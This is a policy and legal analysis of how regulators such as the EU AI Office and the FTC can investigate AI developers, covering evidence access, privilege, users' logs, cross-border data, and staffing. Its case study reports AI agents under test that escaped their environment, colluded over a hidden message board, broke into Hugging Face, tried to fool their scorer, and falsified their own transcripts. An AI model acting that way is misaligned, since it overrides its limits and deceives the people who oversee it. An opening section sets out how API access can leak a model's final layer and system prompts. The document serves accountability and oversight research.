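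Keeping the weights on the developer's machines does not keep all of them secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows how someone with only API access can recover a model's last layer. That layer turns the model's final internal values into a score for every possible next token:

z = W h

Here h is the list of internal values, W is the table of weights in the last layer, and z is the list of scores. Suppose h has 4,000 numbers and z has 100,000. Every list of scores is a combination of the same 4,000 columns of W. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 4,000 lists will find that each new one is a combination of those already collected. This reveals the size of h, and the attacker can then use ordinary linear algebra to recover W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

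The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the attack, which steals one layer of a model, cost less than $20 on some of OpenAI's commercial models. The researchers estimated that it would have cost less than $2,000 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had approved the experiment. The stolen layer is a small part of the model, with 400 million of 200 billion weights (0.2%) in the example given. The survey also reports that simple text queries reliably extract hidden system prompts, including those of commercial products.

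The attack needs an interface that reveals the model's log-probabilities or lets users adjust its scores. Investigators also want log-probabilities to measure how likely a rare answer is, so a regulator cannot avoid them altogether. It could ask for the probabilities of specified answers rather than the full list of scores.

Someone could also copy much of a model's ability by training a cheaper model on its answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query in such an attack may look innocent, and that the suspicious pattern builds up over many requests. A provider normally watches for this in its logs, but the Commission may have had logging switched off for the evaluation, in which case the company might not notice a thief using an official's login. The AI Office therefore needs to monitor its own traffic, and the provider should at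 least be able to count the queries and cut off a sudden surge until officials confirm it is theirs.

### The right to answer the findings

A company needs to see the evidence against it to defend itself, but some of that evidence may belong to its competitors. Articles 7 to 9 of the European Commission's implementing regulation deal with this conflict in cases that may lead to a fine for the provider of a general-purpose model.

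The Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting annexes, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. It can grant more time if the provider asks before the deadline and gives good reasons.

Once the provider has the findings, it can also ask to see the file. Its staff receive every document the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider must name in advance, can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they may not show it to the provider. If one of these advisers goes to work for the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, both the adviser and the provider must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a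 document even from the advisers, and its internal documents stay outside the file.

Companies that supplied the documents have to justify their claims of secrecy. The Commission can set a deadline for them to explain each claim, supply a version with the secrets removed and describe what they removed. If they don't, it may treat the material as not confidential. If it decides to disclose something they want kept secret, they get a week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure in a decision that gives its reasons, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the material.

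This arrangement works well for a rival's price list but less well for a technical dispute. The outside experts may see a test that shows a fault in the model but be unable to ask the model's engineers whether the test was fair. Twenty-one days is also short if the findings rest on 10,000 runs that the provider wants to repeat, and the provider may have no logs of those runs. The Commission should put its full test records in the part of the file that the outside experts can see, and let them rerun a sample under the same secrecy. It could instead treat those records as internal documents, but the provider could then fairly say that it was fined on evidence nobody outside the Commission could check.

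### Judges and lawyers

The Commission investigates, accuses and fines, so companies want a judge involved before officials arrive. Under Article 75a of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office must get a judge's permission for an inspection where national law requires it. As in competition cases, the judge checks that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't question whether the inspection is necessary.

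In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on business emails that the Portuguese competition authority had seized with approval from a public prosecutor but not a judge. According to the judgment, *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026), such seizures can be lawful if national law strictly limits them and a court can fully review them afterwards. But if officials want data from a phone or computer that its owner also uses privately, a court or an independent administrative body must approve first, because the data could reveal a great deal about the person's life. Inspectors at an AI company should therefore expect to need such approval before they search an engineer's own phone.

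Later review cannot fully protect secrets, because a judge cannot make officials forget what they have read. Challenging a Commission decision does not normally suspend it. A company that fears irreversible harm can ask the court for an urgent order, but it must show that its case is at least arguable. A sensible rule would let a judge hear any objection to the removal of weights before officials take them, while the company keeps everything sealed.

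Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer. In the United States, it covers advice from a company's own lawyers as well as outside ones. EU competition law protects only communications about the client's defence with an independent lawyer qualified in Europe. The Court of Justice refused to extend this protection to in-house lawyers in the *Akzo Nobel* case of 2010. The implementing regulation for AI models does not mention privilege, so the courts would probably apply the competition-law rule. An email between an engineer in San Francisco and the company's own lawyer could then be protected from the FTC but open to the AI Office.

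Legal privilege covers advice but not the underlying facts, so a developer can't make its logs or weights privileged by sending them to a lawyer. It may still try to protect an incident report by having lawyers commission it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The court thought the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. A regulator that can run its own test has less reason to fight over reports like this.

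### Whether a test resembles testimony

The privilege against self-incrimination protects people from being forced to testify against themselves. American companies can't claim it, although their employees can in a personal capacity. EU law gives companies a limited version. Under the *Orkem* judgment of 1989, the European Commission can make a company state facts and hand over documents, even if these prove a breach, but can't make it give answers that admit one.

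A company might argue that a model's output is compelled testimony, because officials choose the questions and the model produces new answers in fluent sentences. If officials asked a chatbot whether its developer had skipped a safety assessment and it replied "yes", the reply would look very much like a confession.

Running a model is better seen as examining an object. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996) that the privilege against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as breath or blood samples. Like running a model, a breath test produces a result that did not exist before. The US Supreme Court similarly held in *Gilbert v. California* (1967) that police could make a suspect write something new, because they were examining the handwriting and not relying on the meaning of the words.

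The handwriting case also suggests a limit on how officials should use a chatbot's outputs. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 300 of 10,000 conversations, officials can use those outputs to measure its behaviour. But if it answers "yes" to a question about its own history, they should not treat that as the developer's admission, because the company never made the statement and a language model can produce a false answer about its history as easily as a true one.

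The company does make statements when it helps with a test. If its staff identify a file as the version that served customers on 18 July, they are stating a fact, which the Commission may demand under *Orkem*. A demand to explain why the company's risk assessment was inadequate would be different, because any direct answer would admit the breach. No court appears to have decided these questions for an AI model yet.

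### Users' conversations

Logs contain information about many people who have nothing to do with the investigation, and even staff records raise this problem. When the European Commission demanded Facebook documents that matched certain search terms, Meta's lawyer said the requests had captured relatives' autopsy records and information about children's schools, according to PYMNTS. In October 2020 the president of the EU's General Court ordered a special procedure for sensitive personal documents, according to *EU General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023). A few officials would examine the documents in a virtual data room, with Meta's lawyers present, before any were added to the case file.

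The General Court later dismissed Meta's challenge to the demand, finding that Meta had not shown that the data room gave too little protection (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission*, 2023). In February 2026 an adviser to the higher court recommended rejecting Meta's appeals as well (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

A chatbot's logs may reveal more about a person than a work mailbox does. A court or independent body should, by the reasoning of the July 2026 judgment on phones, give approval before officials read large numbers of users' conversations. The judgment did not concern chat logs, so this is not yet a rule.

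Officials seldom need all the logs. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 will estimate that rate with a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99/10,000) ≈ 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. The estimate is about as precise for a service with ten billion conversations as for one with ten million. The officials should draw the random numbers themselves, so that the company can't choose a flattering sample.

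Sampling usually misses very rare events. If one conversation in a million shows the suspected fault, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing it. The company could instead search all its logs with a program that officials have approved, and show the officials only the matches. Officials would also need to read some of the unmatched conversations, because the program may miss cases. If they read 5,000 of these and find no fault, the true rate among them could still be as high as about 0.06%, or 6,000 missed cases in ten million conversations.

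De-identification means removing or replacing details that identify people, such as names and account numbers. If each user is given a random code, officials can still see whether 50 dangerous answers went to 50 people or one. De-identification reduces the harm from a leak but does not make the logs anonymous. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users under code numbers, and reporters soon identified a woman from her searches. Removing too much can ruin the evidence, as happened with the first sample of ChatGPT logs that OpenAI gave the newspapers suing it. Officials investigating an allegation that a model reveals people's phone numbers, for example, need to see some phone numbers.

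Purpose limits restrict how officials use the logs they obtain. The AI Office can use what it collects under Article 75a only to enforce the EU AI Act, so an official who reads a user's confession of tax fraud should not pass it to the tax authority. Article 78 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and delete it when they no longer need it, and the implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts. Users have little chance to enforce these duties, since most will never learn that an official read their conversation. An independent data protection authority should therefore be able to inspect the regulator's access records.

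### Evidence outside the EU

The AI Office's right to enter premises ends at the EU's borders. National authorities can inspect on its behalf, but each only in its own territory. The weights of the leading American models, and most of the engineers who trained them, are outside the EU.

A dispute between the European Commission and Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment such as airport scanners, may decide how much this matters. In April 2024 the Commission inspected Nuctech's Warsaw and Rotterdam offices over suspected foreign subsidies and asked for employees' mailboxes. The offices replied that these were on their parent company's servers in China. In August 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, reasoning in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024) that the Commission can seek information from outside the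 EU about conduct with substantial effects inside it, because companies could otherwise defeat an investigation by storing their data abroad. The offices had also failed to explain why they couldn't reach the mailboxes, for example from laptops connected to the Chinese servers.

That was not a final ruling. In the main case, the court must decide whether 21 mailboxes were "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", according to Van Bael & Bellis (2026), the law firm representing Nuctech. The court heard the case in April 2026 but does not appear to have ruled on it.

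China's justice ministry responded in May by banning any entity or individual from assisting the EU investigation, Ma reported in *Beijing slams ‘abuse of unilateral tools’ in legal blockade against EU probe*. This was the first time China had used its rules against foreign jurisdiction that it considers unjustified, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (2026). A month later, both the investigation and the court case were still open, Simmons & Simmons noted in *FSR and Nuctech*.

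If the court follows the 2024 reasoning, the AI Office could ask a chatbot company's Dublin office for any message its staff can open, wherever the server is. The United States would find it hard to object in principle, because its CLOUD Act of 2018 makes communications providers hand over data they control abroad. But the Dublin staff probably can't open the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict foreign nationals' access to certain information, so even a willing developer might need its government's permission to show foreign officials everything.

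An order for remote access avoids much of this problem. The power to evaluate a general-purpose model does not depend on where the model runs, and an official in Brussels can send 10,000 prompts to a computer in Iowa. Remote access is a good substitute for entry when officials want to know how the model behaves, but a poor way to find out what managers knew or whether the company connected officials to the right version.

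Authorised representatives mainly help regulators obtain documentation. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must appoint one before it offers a general-purpose model there, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and must supply information on request, but it does not have to hold logs, checkpoints or messages. Legislators could require every representative's mandate to include authority to retrieve these from the parent company, which would prevent an argument like Nuctech's about who has access.

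Cooperation between agencies could give regulators better access to developers abroad. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC use its investigative powers for a foreign agency if the suspected conduct is substantially similar to what the FTC's own consumer laws prohibit. If a developer in San Francisco falsely told customers that it had tested a model, the FTC could demand the records and share them with EU regulators. Skipping an EU risk assessment would not qualify unless it also involved something like deception. The FTC can refuse a request, and its authority to help expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

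Sharing information from the Commission to the FTC is harder. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement that protects it, but the purpose limit in Article 75a could stop the FTC from using inspection records in its own case. The two agencies are examining some of the same companies, so asking those companies for written permission to share would help. Competition authorities often get such waivers in merger cases, though a company that wants a merger approved has more reason to agree.

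The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. This power gives it influence over a company with many European customers, but a restriction does not produce evidence. It would also hurt customers who did nothing wrong, and it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded or a research model not sold in Europe. Urgent restrictions are meant for serious dangers, so the Commission can't impose one merely because a company is slow to hand over its logs.

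A rule on missing evidence would fit that situation better. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. The EU's foreign-subsidies law already lets the Commission decide on the facts available if a company withholds information, but the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models contain no equally clear power. With such a power, the AI Office could presume that a missing log supported the allegation unless the company proved otherwise. The presumption should not apply when a foreign government has actually forbidden disclosure and the company has tried to get permission, since the company would then be punished for a dispute between states.

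## An investigation without compulsory powers: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the first outside investigation at OpenAI's invitation. No authority had ordered it, and the investigators could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. The case therefore helps show how much an investigator can establish by consent and which gaps a legal power would have closed.

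### What OpenAI agreed to

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the records dated from 7 July or later.

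OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models free of charge to analyse the records.

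They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

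### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model and 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test in which an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way, and agents assigned those programs looked for ways to cheat.

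The investigation also changed the understanding of the agents' likely motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many already had a way to produce the answers. A developer that only hid the answers better would therefore have left the main incentive in place.

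Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the 91-page outside report. Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and found the outside report far more revealing. That is one commentator's opinion, but the outside report clearly added to OpenAI's account.

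The investigators also found a useful way to check whether a company has handed over enough. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

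OpenAI then provided a much fuller set of records. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a probable author. With one miss in 100, almost 5% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set, and the check reveals little about agents that wrote no messages. But any investigator could use the same method, as long as the two sets of records come from different sources.

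The fuller set changed the findings considerably. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. They would not have known this if they had left after the two days originally planned.

### What they could not establish

The day before the investigation began, METR listed what a full inquiry into such an incident would need. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reported it, with what the investigators got.

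| What METR wanted for a full inquiry | What it had in this case |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reproduce events | A bit over 90% of the message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, by consent |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| For greater depth, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
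| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The investigators therefore could not say how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. Some questions about the agreed period also remain unanswered, such as why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

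For a regulator, the largest gap concerns what OpenAI's staff knew. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May, and another team found related activity on 27 June. Whether the company was negligent may depend on who received these warnings and what they did about them. The outside investigators had no mandate to find out. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking the report's claims.

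### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

An agent's transcript normally shows each command the agent issued and its result. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had interfered with this record, so that it did not match what the computer had done. In one, the agent issued a command that should have printed the word "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST".

All the cases that METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to read the transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. None of the reasoning about falsification that the investigators saw concerned deceiving people, but an altered record can still mislead a human investigator.

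The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the automated search that produced it missed at least one falsified transcript that the investigators know of. More skilful falsification might leave no trace, but the investigators think it unlikely that this happened, because they would expect to have seen cases between crude tests and perfect concealment. That argument is reasonable for the period they studied, but it would be weaker for the following week, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's own systems.

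The message board's contents may also have been altered before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. By the 19th, agents had obtained permissions that probably allowed them to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw failed attempts to do so but no successful ones, and they had no transcripts from the 19th to check.

Hashes would not have solved this problem, because these entries were false when the computer first recorded them. The investigators had some help from the agents' chains of thought, in which the agents openly discussed the falsification and which they do not seem to have altered. Future investigators may get less help from chains of thought. In a September letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) pointed out that the company had called its next model, GPT-6 Astra, "less monitorable".

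The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to look up the time. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, which could reverse the order of two events.

### An OpenAI model as the investigators' assistant

Three people could not have read all the evidence, because many of the 1,300 transcripts contained several million tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and the full set would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work.

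The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model on which about 5% of the agents had run, to read most of the records. Its safety filters interfered at first because the records contained so much hacking. OpenAI removed the filters and raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the concern, because other agents had approved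 the action.

METR does not claim that Sol lied, but says it could not have ruled that out. Sol had also cooperated with other agents in activity that it recognised as unwanted, which would normally be a reason not to rely on it to summarise others' accounts.

This affects some findings more than others. A simple text search can count messages, and anyone with the data can repeat it. The finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people depends much more on Sol's judgement, so it deserves less confidence.

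In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers on the forum LessWrong asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model or an open-weight one. METR doesn't say. A second model would have its own biases, but people could concentrate on the passages where the two models disagreed. An investigator could also hide invented incidents in the records to measure how many the model finds. If it found only 12 of 20, its failure to find a real incident would be weak evidence that none occurred.

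### Whether this was an independent investigation

Jackson and Ford give the company credit for inviting respected researchers, but object that it "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". One LessWrong commenter argued that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and both sides knew this while negotiating the text.

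METR writes that it needs good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

In his letter, Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted the inquiry, and cited evidence that the agents' activity was wider than the company had acknowledged. Other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Even a thorough review of every record the investigators received might not have revealed these posts.

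In their defence, the investigators say that bringing in outsiders early, while the company is still working out what happened, is very valuable. OpenAI did more than it had first promised. It invited the investigators back twice, answered questions during a busy period and supplied data that exposed the weaknesses of the data it had selected earlier. The investigators also state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can at least see where the noted gaps are, such as some missing context on how the main model was trained and used.

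That assurance is useful, but it covers only what OpenAI removed from the text, not evidence the investigators never received or questions they had agreed not to ask. The critics seem right that OpenAI had too much control for the inquiry to count as fully independent. But the company let through a good deal that was embarrassing, so the report is still good evidence for what it describes, though it does little to show that nothing else happened.

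Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, agrees with the critics that society should not have to rely on companies to share data voluntarily in the future, according to Jackson and Ford. A company that shares data voluntarily can also choose who receives it. When members of Congress asked OpenAI for the logs, it replied but did not send them, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Which powers would have removed which limits

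An ordinary information demand would have let a regulator, rather than OpenAI, choose the questions and the dates covered. If the FTC had a consumer protection or competition ground, it could have asked for everything from May, when OpenAI says its agents were already using such message boards in training, and about the days after 13 July. But OpenAI erased the messages from an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the affected software during a security investigation, and no demand could have recovered them. They would have survived only if OpenAI had already had a duty to copy such records before wiping them.

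OpenAI also selected the transcripts. Officials with a power of inspection could have copied the records or watched staff run the searches. The AI Office has this power for AI systems but not in a case about a model alone, and its officials could use it only in the EU. The FTC has no power to inspect a company's offices like this, but it could demand a written account of how staff chose the files. Officials with either power would still need something like METR's test with random messages, because even honest staff can overlook records.

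To examine the main model, a regulator would need a preservation order and a power to test. It could give the model solvable tasks in some runs and impossible ones in others, and measure how much the impossible tasks contributed to the cheating. The investigators had to infer this from the records. The EU's rules let the AI Office demand the same access that a provider's employees have. If no employee can use the model, that access would not help, and the order would have to require OpenAI to restore the model. OpenAI could also argue that the research exemption covers a model it never released. No US agency has an express power to order such a test. Whoever ran the test would need a more secure environment than the one the agents left in July.

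Investigators with the power to demand training data and records could have looked for the origins of the behaviour. That power would not have been enough for the experiments METR suggests, in which a developer retrains a model without part of its data. None of the main US, UK or EU powers over AI developers expressly covers retraining, which could be extremely expensive for a large model.

An investigator with the power to compel testimony could have questioned people other than the researchers who agreed to talk. OpenAI paused some tests after the security investigation began on 5 July, then approved a restart on 7 July. The FTC could require whoever approved the restart to testify under oath, and demand the messages that person had read. The AI Office can demand the messages, but it cannot compel anyone to give oral evidence when it investigates a model.

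A regulator would also write its own report. OpenAI could still ask it to keep trade secrets out of the public version, but would have to justify each request and could not edit the conclusions. The officials would have read the full text. Because they would not need OpenAI's invitation to the next investigation, they could publish findings the company disliked.

Neither the FTC nor the AI Office had all of these powers in August 2026. The AI Office could not enforce the rules on models until four days after METR and OpenAI reached their agreement.

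### Limits that no power would have removed

A regulator could have taken more than six days, but its investigation could not have been both full and quick. The outside report appeared 36 days after OpenAI first disclosed its role, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after the report. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August and was still assessing replies in early December. A slower inquiry might have explained the July incident much better but still come too late to influence the release of GPT-6 Astra.

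The investigators already had more transcripts than they could read, and a legal order covering May to late July would have produced even more. A regulator could demand faster access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts, but faster access would not reduce the models' errors.

A regulator could have improved some of the unreliable records. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct when every action occurred, but it retrieved exact times for 20 of them, so an order with a longer deadline might have produced more. A regulator could also demand logs from Hugging Face and any other company the agents reached. If a transcript showed a harmless command at the moment Hugging Face's server recorded an intrusion, the contradiction would expose the false entry.

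That comparison is possible only for actions that reached another company's computers. If an agent falsified the record of something it did entirely inside OpenAI's systems, and no separate log existed, investigators with a court order would have obtained only a copy of the false record.

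## Staff, expertise and computing power

The three outside investigators at OpenAI had more transcripts than they could read, even with about $400,000 worth of free model use. A public agency would need more people and more time to investigate the same incident in full, and it might have to pay for its own computing. The agencies with the strongest legal powers over AI companies don't necessarily have the most staff able to use those powers.

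### Who works at these agencies

The EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary answer, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Many of the 140 staff do not work on enforcement. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and innovation policy. The two that enforce the AI Act, one for regulation and compliance and one for safety, had 71 people between them when enforcement began in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That was up from about 30 people working on implementing the Act in December 2024, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024).

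Reports differ on how soon more staff will arrive. McNeil (2026) wrote on 31 July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis expected about 40 more posts to open during 2027. These are probably the same posts, in which case most of the new team was not yet in place when the Office sent its first letters to developers.

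The UK's AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute started with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, but it has no statutory power to demand anything from a developer.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models only by agreement. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The center does not appear to publish a headcount. The FTC can compel documents and testimony, but the roughly 1,100 staff it asked for in its 2026 budget request cover all of its competition and consumer work. It has had an Office of Technology since 2023 but does not appear to publish how many technologists work there.

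National authorities enforce the EU AI Act against most AI systems, though not against general-purpose models. Member states had to choose these authorities by August 2025. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries by March 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that most member states do not yet have the capacity to enforce the Act.

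Spain has created a central AI agency, while Finland divides the work among its existing sector regulators. A Finnish regulator may know its industry well but have nobody who can run a model, whereas a central agency can hire one team to serve every sector. Either arrangement costs money. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the EU AI Act, said that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing experts to technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

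Some national regulators have managed to grow. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many large technology companies under EU privacy law, went from 213 staff in early 2024 to 251, Euronews (2025) reported.

| Body | Latest staff figure | Can it compel documents? | Can it compel a test of a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, with 71 in the two enforcement units (2026) | Yes | Yes |
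| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (August 2025) | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not published | No | No |
| FTC | About 1,100 for all its work (2026 budget request) | Yes, and testimony | No express power |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Varies; many countries had listed no contact point by March 2026 | Yes, for AI systems | Yes, for AI systems but not general-purpose models |

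### How many people the AI Office needs

Pour Demain, a European think tank, has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph's summary of its reasoning, the AI Office's expected staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement it will have to do. Christoph adds that the unit for the riskiest models is small and that few independent evaluators are qualified to help it. Since the 2026 amendments, the Office has also had to supervise many chatbots and other AI systems.

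If all 40 new posts are filled, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people, 49 short of that target. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in those units, and much sooner. Both numbers are hard to judge without some idea of how much work an investigation takes.

### An estimate for one investigation

No regulator appears to have published the cost of investigating a general-purpose model, so the figures below are assumptions. They describe a fairly demanding case, in which one provider's agent caused harm over several months and the regulator must examine documents, interview staff and test the model.

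| Task | Person-days | Of which technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, preservation notice and legal demands | 100 | 20 |
| Copying and checking the evidence | 60 | 50 |
| Reading logs and documents | 200 | 100 |
| 20 interviews, at 4 person-days each | 80 | 30 |
| Designing and running tests | 120 | 120 |
| Findings, the company's reply and access to the file | 160 | 50 |
| Final report and management | 80 | 30 |
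| **Total** | **800** | **400** |

If one person works 200 days a year, 800 person-days is four years of one person's work. At $175,000 a year for salary, pension and office costs, that comes to $700,000. The METR inquiry took only 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises, but that figure excludes preparation and writing, and METR did not investigate the company's management.

The usage costs are larger than the wages. If the regulator has as many records as METR did, having two different models read them would cost $800,000, at $400,000 per reading. Officials could then check the passages where the models disagree. A test with 10,000 agent runs, 2 million tokens per run and an average price of $5 per million tokens would add $100,000.

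The cost of secure computing depends on where the test takes place. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes of memory. Sixteen chips with 192 gigabytes each would hold it and leave about a terabyte for activations and other working data. At $4 per chip-hour, running the chips for 60 days would cost 16 × 24 × 60 × $4 ≈ $92,000. An isolated room, guards, encrypted storage and a test break-in by outsiders might bring the total to $400,000. Officials would avoid most of this cost by using the developer's own machines.

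The whole investigation would then cost about $2 million. A simpler case, such as a false statement that internal documents contradict, might take 200 person-days and almost no computing. An incident like the one at Hugging Face could easily take three times the estimate.

How many such cases an agency can run depends on its other work. Staff at the AI Office also write guidance, answer companies' questions and read incident reports. If they spend 40% of their time on investigations, the annual number is:

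cases = staff × 0.4 × 200 ÷ person-days per case

The table applies this formula twice, to all staff and to technical staff alone, assuming that 35% of the staff are technical.

| Staff | Cases if anyone could do any task | Cases with the technical staff available |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (a national authority) | 2 | 1.4 |
| 71 (the AI Office's two units in August 2026) | 7 | 5 |
| 111 (with the posts expected in 2027) | 11 | 8 |
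| 160 (Pour Demain's minimum for 2030) | 16 | 11 |

The number of engineers limits the agency well before the total headcount does. The two units would have about 2,000 technical person-days a year, enough for five standard cases, which seems reasonable for an industry with perhaps a dozen leading developers. If the Commission investigated both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each case took three times the standard effort, those two cases would need 2,400 person-days, more than the units have for the whole year.

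These results depend on the assumptions. If AI tools halved the time officials spend reading, technical work per case would fall from 400 to 350 person-days, and the same staff could handle just under six cases instead of five. If only a fifth of the staff were technical, 71 people could handle fewer than three.

### Pay, nationality and borrowed staff

Higher pay is the obvious remedy. Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000 with very little tax, which is a good salary almost anywhere in Europe, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. A regulator can't match that but may not need to. The UK institute pays more than the civil service normally does and has recruited senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Paying 25 engineers an extra $130,000 each would cost $3.25 million a year, which is less than the cost of two investigations.

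The AI Office in Brussels has hiring problems besides pay. Commission staff must be EU citizens, the Commission is under political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, and candidates have taken other jobs while waiting months for an answer. The UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and at least two members of the AI Office's staff moved there in 2025. Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following September.

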